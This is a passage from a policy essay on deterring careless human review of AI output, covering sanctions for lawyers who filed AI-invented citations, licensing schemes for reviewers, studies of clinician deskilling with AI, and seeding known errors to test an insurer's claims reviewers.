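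In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, after they cited cases that ChatGPT had invented and then misled the court about it. The story was widely reported, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls hoping that the coverage would "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake.

The lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions about such filings. It held 116 cases from around the world on 25 May 2025. By October 2026 it held 2,203, of which 1,264 dated from 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). Many involve people without a lawyer, but American decisions involving lawyers also rose, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. Those counts come from Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), which a legal-software vendor compiled from the same database.

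Courts have responded with larger and more varied penalties. Vaquill summarises 19 American cases that cost lawyers between $2,000 and about $110,000. Most of the $110,000 was the other side's legal fees. Colorado suspended a lawyer's licence, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, barred two lawyers from practising before it for six months. In Canada, a lawyer had to pay the Law Society of Ontario $31,150 in costs, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

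Some lawyers get caught more than once. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases up to October 2025 and found five lawyers who appeared in more than one, including one who appeared four times within 30 days. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York lawyer whose motion cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. When the judge demanded an explanation, his reply contained another false citation, and he then filed a brief with another invented case. He had put the original brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself.

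Penalties haven't worked better partly because some lawyers didn't know that AI output needed checking. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that lawyers in the early cases repeatedly said they hadn't known AI could make things up, or had thought of it as a legal database. In the incentive model, a lawyer who believes the error rate is zero gains nothing from checking, however large the penalty. That excuse is much weaker after three years of publicity, but tools sold specifically for legal research can still mislead people. *Commit or Abstain?* cites one evaluation in which such tools invented or misrepresented something in 17 to 33 percent of queries.

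Lack of time is another likely reason. Pfefferkorn found that 90 percent of the firms in her cases were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Many American lawyers work in firms that small, which probably explains part of that figure. But a lawyer who works alone often has nobody to check her work, and looking up cases takes time she could spend on another client.

Judges punish dishonesty as well as failure to check. Vaquill reports that the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and said she would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had accepted responsibility. Leniency for candour encourages lawyers to confess once someone has caught them, but it also slightly reduces the penalty they can expect for failing to check.

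Courts don't agree on how to treat someone who signs without reading. In a Wyoming case in Vaquill's list, one lawyer drafted a motion with AI and two colleagues signed it unread. The judge fined the drafter $3,000 and the colleagues $1,000 each. In Mississippi, a judge ordered local lawyers who hadn't reviewed their colleagues' filings to pay $1,000 each and removed them from the case. But Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware judge who let a local lawyer off after he said he had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors. A reviewer whose employer gives her too little time might hope for the same leniency.

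### What the counts can't show

NPR (2026) concluded that the sanctions don't seem to have had much effect, but the rising number of decisions isn't enough to show that. The 361 decisions in roughly the first nine months of 2026 amount to about 2.3 times the previous year's rate, but nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs lawyers file. If lawyers' use of AI grew faster than the number of decisions, the share of their AI-assisted briefs with invented cases may have fallen. We also don't know how many such briefs there would have been without sanctions.

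The counts also depend on how closely filings are checked, and courts and opposing lawyers may be finding more of the mistakes now that they know to look. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found totals of 1,058, 889 and 797 American cases in three sources in early June 2026. All three miss filings in which nobody noticed the invented case, or the judge noticed but didn't mention it in a decision. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* argues that federal courts should publish totals of the sanctions they impose, because without central records nobody can tell whether larger penalties deter more lawyers. For now, much of the evidence comes from Charlotin, who has told reporters that he is getting tired of maintaining the database.

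Lawyers and people who represent themselves can both be fined, but only lawyers can lose a licence, so comparing the two groups gives a rough check on the effect of that threat. If it were making lawyers much more careful, their share of the cases might have fallen. Lawyers accounted for about 42 percent of the American cases in the data Pfefferkorn downloaded in October 2025, and about 40 percent in Vaquill's count a year later. So there is little sign that professional sanctions have made a large difference, although the two groups' use of AI may have grown at different rates.

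Better software hasn't solved the problem either. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight successive ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting tasks. The early models got about 25 percent of their citations wrong, counting only nonexistent cases and mismatched names. The error rate fell to 1.2 percent for the best model from mid-2024, but rose again to 6.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so a careful lawyer had more to check.

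Other people can suffer more than the person who signs. The New York lawyer with the 14 nonexistent cases had to pay $38,877.59 of the other side's costs, but his client lost the whole case when the judge entered a default judgment. Nebraska's highest court dismissed a client's divorce appeal after a similar failure. The opposing side also has to spend time searching for cases that don't exist, and the ABA Journal reports that at least one court has reminded lawyers of their duty to check each other's citations.

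Invented citations are also unusually easy to detect. The filing is usually public, the other side wants to find mistakes in it, and anyone with a legal database can check that a case doesn't exist. Subtler errors are harder to find. When Liu and colleagues planted errors in real briefs, a GPT-5 agent looking for them found only 53 percent of the wrong page references. A mistaken insurance denial is similarly hard to detect, because it sits in a private file and the patient may never learn which document the reviewer overlooked. Legislators who want to deter careless reviewers by threatening punishment should therefore expect a smaller share of them to be caught than of careless lawyers.

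## Licensing the people who review AI decisions

Punishment can deter careless reviewers only if somebody finds their mistakes. Licensing can act earlier, by excluding people who can't recognise a wrong recommendation and removing reviewers who lose that ability.

Operators of American nuclear reactors hold one of the strictest licences for supervising automated machinery. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each operator for a particular plant. To qualify, she trains there under supervision, passes a written examination, and shows on a simulator that she can handle faults. Once licensed, she takes an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years. She must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. If she doesn't, she has to spend 40 hours on shift under a licensed operator's direction before she can work the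 controls alone again. The licence expires after six years, and the commission can suspend or revoke it earlier if she breaks its conditions.

Training alone doesn't bar anyone from reviewing AI decisions. The EU AI Act's competence requirement, for example, mostly leaves deployers to judge their own staff. A regulator can check that staff attended a course, but Bauer calls such records a poor proxy for effective oversight. He cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance. A voluntary certificate does a little more than a course if it requires passing an exam, and it may help the holder get a better job, but people without one can still do the work.

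Several proposals would license something other than the reviewer. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants three-tier licensing for companies that develop the most advanced AI. An article in CDO Magazine proposes licences for AI agents that do the work of doctors, lawyers and other professionals, and one in the Law Gazette argues for regulating the people who design AI systems as a profession. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would create a state register of AI auditors, who assess a company's systems but don't decide individual cases. Any of these might improve the software the insurer buys, but the insurer would still need to know whether its reviewers can find the mistakes that remain.

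### Relying on a medical licence

The easiest option for a legislator is to use an existing licence. California, for example, lets only a physician or another competent clinician deny care as medically unnecessary. The state doesn't have to write an examination or set up a new authority. A physician who signs denials dishonestly also risks her right to treat patients, which matters far more to her than one job at an insurer.

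A medical licence certifies that a doctor can practise medicine, but licensing exams don't test whether she notices when software is wrong. The Cigna doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial were licensed, as were the lawyers who cited invented cases. American states generally ask doctors for continuing education rather than making them retake their licensing exams. A doctor who last treated a patient 15 years ago may therefore still be signing denials if her employer considers her competent in the clinical issues.

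Reviewers may not all need to be doctors. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that overseers may be experts in the task or may learn to detect AI failures without that expertise. At the insurer, a clerk who knew that the software often overlooks scanned letters could find many wrong denials by opening the letters, but she couldn't judge whether a patient's heart condition makes waiting dangerous. People tend to improve on an AI's results only when they are better than it at the task, so clinical knowledge seems the safer requirement for serious denials.

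### Pilots and their simulators

Airline pilot licensing comes closer to testing how well people supervise a machine. In the United States, pilots normally need 1,500 flying hours to work for an airline, and captains need a separate qualification for each type of large aircraft. Under the standard rules, a captain must pass a proficiency check every year, with another check or a simulator session in between. She must also have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

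Pilots and reactor operators train on simulators, which can present emergencies they may never meet at work. The examiner knows the right response and can see whether the candidate finds it. The insurer has no simulator, but it could test reviewers on some of its thousands of old claims if a panel of doctors agreed on the right answers. Doctors will sometimes disagree, for example about whether a back operation is necessary, and the insurer would have to leave those claims out, although they may be the ones where a reviewer's judgement matters most.

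### Supervisors of driverless vehicles

Germany already sets qualifications for people who supervise an AI system in operation. The transport ministry's regulation on driverless vehicles, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), requires a "technical supervisor" who can approve manoeuvres or switch off the self-driving function remotely. If a delivery van blocks the lane, she might have to approve crossing a solid line. She decides on such requests herself (in the loop) and oversees the rest of the journey (on the loop). When a vehicle has stopped itself for safety, she must find out why and record the reason before letting it continue.

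The supervisor must have a degree or a state technician's qualification in a field such as automotive or electrical engineering. She also needs the manufacturer's training on that vehicle, a driving licence of the right class, a satisfactory criminal record and no more than three penalty points for driving offences. A criminal record check would make sense for other reviewers too, since *Secure human oversight of AI* considers the extreme case of someone who takes an oversight job to sabotage it.

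A supervisor may use assistants who have no engineering qualification but have at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. These assistants must retrain with the manufacturer every year and pass a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. The same provision sets no yearly test for the supervisor.

None of these people holds a personal licence. The authority checks their qualifications when it approves the area where the vehicles will drive, and it must withdraw that approval if it learns that the company no longer has qualified staff. The company therefore has to keep qualified staff or lose the use of its vehicles. A regulator could similarly withdraw the insurer's permission to use its claims software whenever the insurer lacked qualified reviewers.

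Bitkom, which represents German technology companies, argued in its response to the draft, *Stellungnahme Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung (AFGBV) des BMDV* (2022), that the degree requirement would make hiring harder without making anyone safer. The provision for assistants partly addresses that complaint, but Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) still called for more practical rules on technical supervision. Bitkom has a point about degrees, because an engineering course doesn't teach anyone when it is safe to cross a solid line, and the assistants' practical test is much closer to the job.

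German law treats remote driving as a separate occupation because the person at the control station steers the vehicle and counts as its driver. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's draft *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2024) was meant to support the car industry's transformation, protect jobs and meet climate targets, and the final regulation took effect in December 2025. An ordinary driving test is a poor guide to whether someone can do this work, since the driver sees the road only through cameras. Britain has chosen to license companies, and under the Automated Vehicles Act a business that runs vehicles with nobody in charge inside will need an operator's licence.

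### A licence for everyone who uses AI

No law appears to create a general licence for people who review AI decisions. The closest proposal may be in *The AI Driver's Licence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. It proposes a licence for anyone who uses a system that the EU AI Act classifies as high-risk. Companies that offer these systems would have to check that their users had the licence. An international body would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would audit them.

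The essay proposes a single licence for all such systems, with five to twelve hours of study and examination, no background check and no expiry date. It concedes that fast progress in AI might justify a time limit. Those hours would be enough to teach the insurer's reviewers what automation bias is, but would hardly show that they can find a wrong denial. Because one licence covers all the systems, a person who qualified on hiring software could also start reviewing medical claims immediately.

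Another worry is that independent organisations competing to issue licences could win customers by making their examinations easier. According to the essay, the cheapest and most convenient organisations would do best, which it describes as an advantage. One commenter objected that such licences would reward obedience to whatever rules a committee and some pressure groups had agreed on, and that governments would be more likely to use them against business competitors than to make AI safer.

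### Does licensing raise quality?

Studies of other occupations give that commenter some support. A 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only 2 of 12 studies, but with higher prices in 9 of 11.

Midwives are an exception. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) compared American states that began licensing midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and estimated that licensing reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7 percent. Midwives attended about half of American births at the start of that period, and many had no formal training, so even a basic requirement could keep out people who were doing harm or make them get training. Modern nurse-midwives are already well trained, and Sara Markowitz and colleagues (2017) found that some states' rules requiring a doctor's involvement in their practice made no clear difference to babies' health.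 A reviewer's licence would probably also help most where employers would otherwise hire people who know little about the subject.

Licensing also makes workers scarcer and more expensive. Licensed workers typically earn an estimated 10 to 15 percent more than unlicensed ones, and Peter Blair and Bobby Chung (2019) estimated that licensing shrinks an occupation's workforce by 17 to 27 percent. If the insurer had to pay its reviewers 15 percent more, or $69 an hour, careful review would cost $115,000 a month instead of $100,000. If it kept the same budget, it would have to cut the time per claim from 10 minutes to 8.7, which could undo some of the benefit of better reviewers.

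The people who run a licensing board may also use it to protect themselves from competition. In North Carolina, a board made up mostly of practising dentists told people who weren't dentists to stop offering teeth whitening, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the board wasn't immune from antitrust law. A board of licensed claims reviewers would have a similar interest in declaring that more and more decisions need a licensed reviewer, much as Schulman feared.

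### How much practice is enough?

Rules under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 require doctors who interpret mammograms in the United States to read 960 every two years. A doctor who has read too few must work under supervision before reading alone again. The Act also requires clinics to have processes for auditing medical outcomes (Spelic, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2007, *United States radiological health activities*).

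Other countries require doctors to read far more mammograms. *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances* gives minimums of 2,000 a year in Australia and 5,000 in European countries. It cites eight studies that found no relationship between how many mammograms doctors read and the share of cancers they find, five in which doctors who read more found a larger share, and one that found a curved relationship. The evidence on false alarms is just as mixed.

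Reading too many mammograms may also be a problem. *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists' preferences* describes a Norwegian study in which doctors performed best when they read between 4,000 and 10,000 a year. Above that, they found a smaller share of cancers, possibly because of fatigue and time pressure. Most licences set only a minimum amount of practice, but this result may be a reason to set a maximum as well.

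A minimum can also give the authority enough cases to judge someone. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* calculates that a doctor has to read about 2,770 screening mammograms a year before anyone can be 95 percent confident that her performance is adequate. The American average is 1,777. In the practice studied, a year of data was enough to judge how often each doctor called patients back for more tests, but not how well she detected cancer. Cancer is so rare in screening that 480 mammograms contain only two or three cases.

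The insurer's reviewers would get plenty of practice. About 12 people working full time could review its 10,000 claims a month, so each would handle about 10,000 a year and see roughly 500 wrong recommendations. But nobody tells reviewers which recommendations were wrong, so a reviewer could get through all 10,000 claims without learning that she always misses the same kind of mistake. A radiologist, by contrast, can eventually find out which of her patients had cancer.

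### Losing skill while using AI

A one-time licence is reliable only if people keep the skill they had when they qualified. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that reviewers stay competent by doing the work that AI is taking over, so better software may leave them worse at supervising it. It also claims that in many cases today, reviewers could no longer do the work without AI, but gives no measurements of reviewers to support this.

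*Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that directly showed clinicians losing skill after exposure to AI. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), looked at four Polish clinics that started using AI at the end of 2021 to spot growths in the bowel. The clinics used the AI on some days but not others, so the researchers could compare doctors' unaided examinations in the three months before the AI arrived with those in the three months after.

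The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 unaided examinations before they began using AI and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. Differences in the patients' age and sex didn't explain the fall. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. The doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after, which is too few to conclude much.

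Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested a simpler explanation in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. The actual increase was probably larger, because the researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the AI arrived. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months and thought the doctors might only have changed their habits.

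The researchers told The Hospitalist they were surprised that detection rates fell more in clinics where they had started higher. But chance could produce the same pattern, since an unusually good three months is often followed by more ordinary ones. In a later reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues described it as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

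| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only clear change was that less experienced doctors improved while they had AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, because the researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work during a period when the doctors still used AI on other days. The insurer's reviewers would use their software every day, so their situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors.

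The Norwegian result could also hide a decline, because the less experienced doctors were still learning. The last phase came about 17 months after the first on average, so growing experience might have offset any loss. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. Starting out with AI might even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six people.

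Relying on automation may erode thinking skills more than manual ones. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without the map display and recognising instrument failures. Reviewing claims depends much more on this kind of thinking than on manual skill.

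van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer to speak of "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, doctors practise that part less and may pay more attention to something else, which is harmless until the tool fails or misleads them. They want hospitals to schedule regular work with the AI switched off, and to measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately. That second recommendation matters for a licence, because the colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors worked alone and not how often they caught the AI's mistakes. A reviewer might get worse at deciding claims unaided while getting better at recognising her software's usual errors.

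### A specimen licence for the insurer's reviewers

A state that wanted to license the insurer's reviewers might combine terms from these schemes as follows.

| Term | Specimen rule | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Covers denials of surgery recommended by one named system, with a short new test after each major update | Pilots and reactor operators have similar limits; untested for reviewers |
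| Entry | A relevant clinical licence and an examination on 130 old claims. She must correct at least 18 of 30 wrong recommendations and change no more than 6 of 100 correct ones | Strong reasons to require subject knowledge and measure both rates; the pass marks are guesses |
| Supervised practice | A licensed reviewer checks her first 240 claims | American mammography rules use this number; no evidence that it suits claims |
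| Recurrent examination | Every year on new claims, partly without the AI's recommendation | The Polish study supports frequent checks; the Norwegian trial weakens the case |
| Minimum practice | 1,000 claims a year, including 50 a quarter that she decides before seeing the AI's recommendation | Mixed results on volume; nobody has shown that unaided practice preserves this skill |
| Maximum workload | 48 claims a day | Clear at the extremes, but no study supports this exact limit |
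| Suspension | She works under supervision after failing an examination and loses her licence for signing unread files. An insurer that exceeds the workload limit may not use the software | Reactor and driverless-vehicle rules have similar sanctions; their effect on errors is unknown |

The careful reviewer, who catches 70 percent of errors and wrongly changes 3 percent of correct recommendations, would pass this entry examination about 89 percent of the time. A reviewer who catches only half the errors would pass a bit more than one time in six. With three attempts, that reviewer's chance of passing at least once would rise to about 44 percent, so the authority would have to limit retakes or require more training between them.

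At 10 minutes per claim, the examination takes almost 22 hours, or $1,300 of a reviewer's time. Examining all 12 reviewers once a year would cost $15,600, about 1.3 percent of what the insurer spends on careful review. Paying the doctors who decide the correct answers would add to that. The total seems affordable for an insurer this size. A small employer with one reviewer would find it harder to assemble a panel of doctors and would probably have to share an examination with others.

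The examination would probably overstate how well every candidate finds errors. Errors make up 23 percent of the examination's claims but only 5 percent of the insurer's, and people find a larger share of errors when errors are more common. To include 30 errors at the insurer's rate, the authority would need 600 claims and 100 hours per candidate.

Of the licence's terms, the workload limit may help a conscientious reviewer most. If her manager told her to finish 200 claims by the evening, she could answer that if she did, she would lose her licence and the insurer would lose its software. An employee who had only taken a training course could not give that answer.

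A licensing exam cannot show how carefully a reviewer works day to day. A reviewer who usually skims will read every page when her licence depends on it, and may well pass. Planting errors among the claims she normally reviews would be more likely to reveal that she skims.

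## Red-team tests of people and AI working together

Running the insurer's software on 10,000 old claims could confirm that it is right on 95 percent of them, but wouldn't show how many wrong decisions reach patients, because the reviewers also affect the result. With the same software, the careful reviewer leaves 435 wrong decisions a month, while one who objects too readily could leave nearly 1,300. Airports have a similar problem when they buy new X-ray machines. *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used* treats a security checkpoint as a combination of people and equipment, because an officer must look at the image and decide whether the bag is dangerous.

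Audits of AI developers, such as those in Illinois's SB 315, cover the company that builds the model, so they don't fill this gap. An auditor could be satisfied with the insurer's AI provider without knowing whether the insurer's reviewers open the medical record. The proposed tests would have to take place at the insurer, with its own staff, software and caseload.

Some of these tests would measure how often the process fails by planting errors of known kinds and counting how many got through. Others would look for weaknesses that nobody had thought of, such as a scanner that leaves out the back of double-sided letters. Reviewers may also face people who try to deceive or pressure them, so a thorough test should include such attempts.

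### Checklists or measured performance

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum describe two ways a regulator might check whether a company meets the EU AI Act's oversight duties. An auditor could use a checklist to check whether the overseer has been told about automation bias, whether she has had training and whether there is a stop button. Or the regulator could require a study in which overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice its errors, intervene when necessary and override it correctly.

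The insurer could easily pass the checklist. Its reviewers are trained and can reverse any recommendation, and none of the questions would reveal that they spend 30 seconds on each claim. The regulator could add a question about time, but Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that it could keep adding questions indefinitely. They also worry about audits that rely on explanations after the fact, since a company can defend almost any arrangement as the best possible.

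Measuring performance is much more expensive. It requires people who know how to design experiments, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test after software updates or staff changes. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two approaches, for example by testing performance only when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. That might miss the insurer, whose checklist answers would be clear. It would be safer to choose which processes to test according to how much harm a wrong decision could do.

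Neither approach works well when people disagree about what counts as an error, as they often do about fairness. It is therefore easier to use seeded errors to test whether a reviewer notices an overlooked letter than to test whether she notices discrimination.

### Planting an error and following it through

The insurer first has to define failure, for example as "a patient receives a denial of surgery that the policy covers". This definition involves more than the reviewer's judgement. She might spot the error and reverse the denial, but a manager or a software fault could then restore it. Testers should therefore follow each planted claim through to the letter the patient would have received.

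Next, the testers create the seeded errors. They might take an old claim that a panel of doctors agrees the insurer should pay, keep a verified copy, and replace the software's recommendation with a plausible denial. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes testing AI systems' judgement in science in a similar order, by establishing the right answer independently, preserving it, and then introducing one known error. With only one error in each claim, the testers know exactly what a reviewer missed.

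Seeded errors should resemble the mistakes the software makes. The insurer can find some of these in successful appeals and by having doctors recheck a random sample of claims. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI companies record defects in work their systems produce, including how serious each defect was, how long it took to find, and whether a person had reviewed the work. The insurer could use a similar log to see which real errors get past its reviewers and decide which kinds to plant.

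The testers can then mix the planted claims into a reviewer's live work or give her a simulated day of claims. Live work shows how she behaves when she is tired or behind schedule. A simulation is safer and can include very rare disasters, but she knows she is being tested. Comparing her results in the two settings can also be informative. *Known Good, Known Bad* makes a similar comparison for an AI, between its answers under neutral instructions and its answers when explicitly asked to audit the material. A reviewer who finds an error only when told to look for one needs a different remedy from a reviewer who can't recognise it even then.

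In live work, the planted claims have to look like the rest, with ordinary file numbers, dates and scanning faults. Each reviewer should get different planted claims, because colleagues talk to each other. The reviewers should know that the insurer plants errors, but not when or where. Telling them is fairer and gives them a reason to read more carefully.

Scoring a reviewer only on the errors she misses would reward her for rejecting everything. False overrides are easier to find than misses, because every override leaves a changed recommendation that a doctor can recheck, while a miss looks like any other case in which she agreed with the software. The careful reviewers change 635 recommendations a month, and a doctor who rechecked 100 of those would expect to find about 45 that the reviewers should have left alone.

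A planted denial must never affect a real patient. The testers should use copies of files under invented names, and the insurer's system should block any letter or payment that results. The system should also keep the fake claims out of the data the provider uses to improve the software. The insurer has to allow reviewers time for these extra claims, or real patients will wait longer.

Once the testers know what went wrong, the insurer can fix it. Gaube and colleagues argue that good oversight depends on people, technology and organisation together, so retraining the reviewer may be the wrong fix. If six reviewers miss the same letter on page 40, moving letters to the front of the file might work better. The insurer then has to test again with new errors, because the reviewers will remember the old ones. It can still use the old errors in training. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic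 AI* (2026) says training should include cases in which the AI's output is known to be wrong.

### How many seeded errors are enough?

To be 95 percent confident that a reviewer catches more than 80 percent of errors, the insurer can test her with 14 seeded errors and require her to find them all. A reviewer who catches exactly 80 percent of errors would find all 14 only about 4.4 percent of the time (0.8¹⁴). If the insurer allows one miss, it needs 22 seeded errors, because the same reviewer would miss at most one of those about 4.8 percent of the time.

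A reviewer handles about 40 claims a day. If 1 percent of them contain seeded errors, she receives two such claims every five working days, so it takes 35 working days to test her on 14 errors and 55 to test her on 22. If the insurer wanted a separate result for each of five kinds of error, it would need 14 of each, or 70 in total, which would take 175 working days.

This standard is also hard for good reviewers to meet. Someone who catches 90 percent of errors has only a 23 percent chance of finding all 14, and a 34 percent chance of missing at most one of 22. Failing to find them all doesn't prove that her catch rate is below 80 percent, so it would be unfair to suspend her licence over a single miss.

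The insurer can test the process as a whole much faster. At a 1 percent seeding rate, its 12 reviewers together see about 100 seeded errors a month. If they catch 70, their combined catch rate is probably between 60 and 79 percent. The insurer can then tell a regulator roughly how well the process works, though the average might not reveal one reviewer who skims.

All of this assumes that the planted errors are similar to the ones that matter. That assumption is weakest for AI agents, which can go wrong in many ways over a long task. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list all of an agent's possible sequences of actions in advance, and that testing long tasks thoroughly costs more than most deployers can afford. They conclude that people have to supervise agents while they run. Planted errors could still show whether those supervisors notice known problems, but a good score would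 be weaker evidence that they would notice new ones.

Testers also have little evidence from real workplaces to help them design these tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on oversight either uses artificial tasks or is purely conceptual.

### Making careful reading pay

In the incentive model, careful reading saved the insurer's reviewer an expected $5 per claim in penalties but took $10 worth of her time, so she skimmed. The main problem was that the authorities traced only 2 percent of missed errors back to her. By contrast, the insurer always knows when she misses a seeded error.

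Suppose it fines her $1,000 each time. Careful reading raises her chance of catching an error from 20 to 70 percent, so at 1 percent seeding it saves her another 0.01 × 0.5 × $1,000, or $5, per claim, which brings her to break-even. At 2 percent seeding, careful reading saves her $15 per claim in total, so she comes out ahead.

| Share of claims with a seeded error | Value to her of careful reading, if the software is right 95% of the time | If the software is right 99% of the time |
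|---|---|---|
| None | $5 | $1 |
| 1% | $10 | $6 |
| 2% | $15 | $11 |

Seeding errors also makes her incentive less dependent on how often the software fails. When the provider improves the software, real errors become rarer, but the insurer can still plant as many as it likes.

However, fines this large would be hard to impose. Even when the careful reviewer reads everything, she misses 30 percent of errors, so at 1 percent seeding she would lose an average of $120 a day out of about $400 in pay. The insurer could instead pay her a $1,000 bonus for each seeded error she finds. That would give her the same incentive but add $280 a day, or 70 percent, to the cost of her work. A realistic scheme would probably use the scores to decide who needs retraining or supervision. Reviewers would presumably care about that, but nobody can say in advance whether it would motivate them as much as $1,000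 would.

### When errors are rare

Seeding may help reviewers find errors even if nobody punishes them for a miss. Wolfe and colleagues found in their tool searches that people tend to miss rare targets, and this tendency is hard to correct. Researchers have tried making people wait before they answer, filming them, and showing them which parts of an image they haven't looked at, but none of these got rid of the problem.

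Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had more success with planted targets. They asked students to search screens of similar letters for a T or an O, and in some sessions added screens that always contained one of them. After each added screen, the students saw where the letter had been. In one experiment with 32 students, the share of real targets they found rose from 68.0 to 75.6 percent. False alarms didn't increase, so the students had become better at telling screens with a target from screens without one.

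But in another experiment, students got no better at finding a letter that the researchers never planted. Eye tracking suggested that this was because the planted targets made people look first at shapes that resembled the planted letter, rather than examine more of the screen. If the insurer planted only overlooked physiotherapy letters, its reviewers might get better at finding those but not at noticing that the software had misread a heart condition.

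The number of planted errors probably matters too. In the 32-student experiment, the extra screens doubled the share of screens that contained a target from 20 to 40 percent. Adding 100 planted errors to the insurer's 10,000 claims would raise the share of wrong recommendations only from 5 to about 5.9 percent. To double that share, the insurer would have to plant about 556 errors a month, and reviewing them carefully would cost $5,560. Becker and colleagues think that planted targets help mainly by making people believe targets are more common, so planting errors at a 1 percent rate may catch reviewers who skim but do little to improve anyone's attention. The experiment also used letters on a screen, so its results may not apply to reviewing medical files.

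### Tests in other fields

Several industries already test people and technology together, and their experience is mixed.

| Test | Who runs it | How often | Did performance improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted images in airport X-rays | The X-ray machines, with managers monitoring scores | During ordinary work | Similar methods work in the laboratory; the effect on real threats is unknown |
| Covert tests at American airports | Local staff, headquarters staff and outside auditors | About 6,500 a year in the main local programme by 2016 | Auditors saw no improvement in certain systems by 2015; later results are classified |
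| Mock attacks on American nuclear plants | The federal regulator | Every three years at each plant | No clear change, with few failures throughout |
| British breast-screening test sets | University researchers | Every year | Hard to tell from test scores |
| User tests of medical devices in the United States | Manufacturers | Before sale | Tests can improve a design; the overall effect is unclear |
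| Simulated cyberattacks on EU financial firms | Specialist testers, with a public authority overseeing them | Generally at least every three years | Results are confidential |
| Fake phishing emails | Employers | Varies | Very slightly, in a large study |

### Fake bombs in real luggage

*Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tests its officers with fake threats. An X-ray machine adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and the officer is supposed to spot it. Managers check each officer's score every month and send anyone below a target to remedial training. Under EU rules, an officer with a low score must also pass a test before returning to screening.

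*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport detected 88 percent of the planted images. But 51 officers from that airport rated a sample of 600 images and judged that about a third looked wrong. Sometimes a weapon appeared to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lay in plain view on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would leave it. These faults were much more common when the machine placed a weapon among loose items in a tray (65 percent of images) than in a bag (8 percent).

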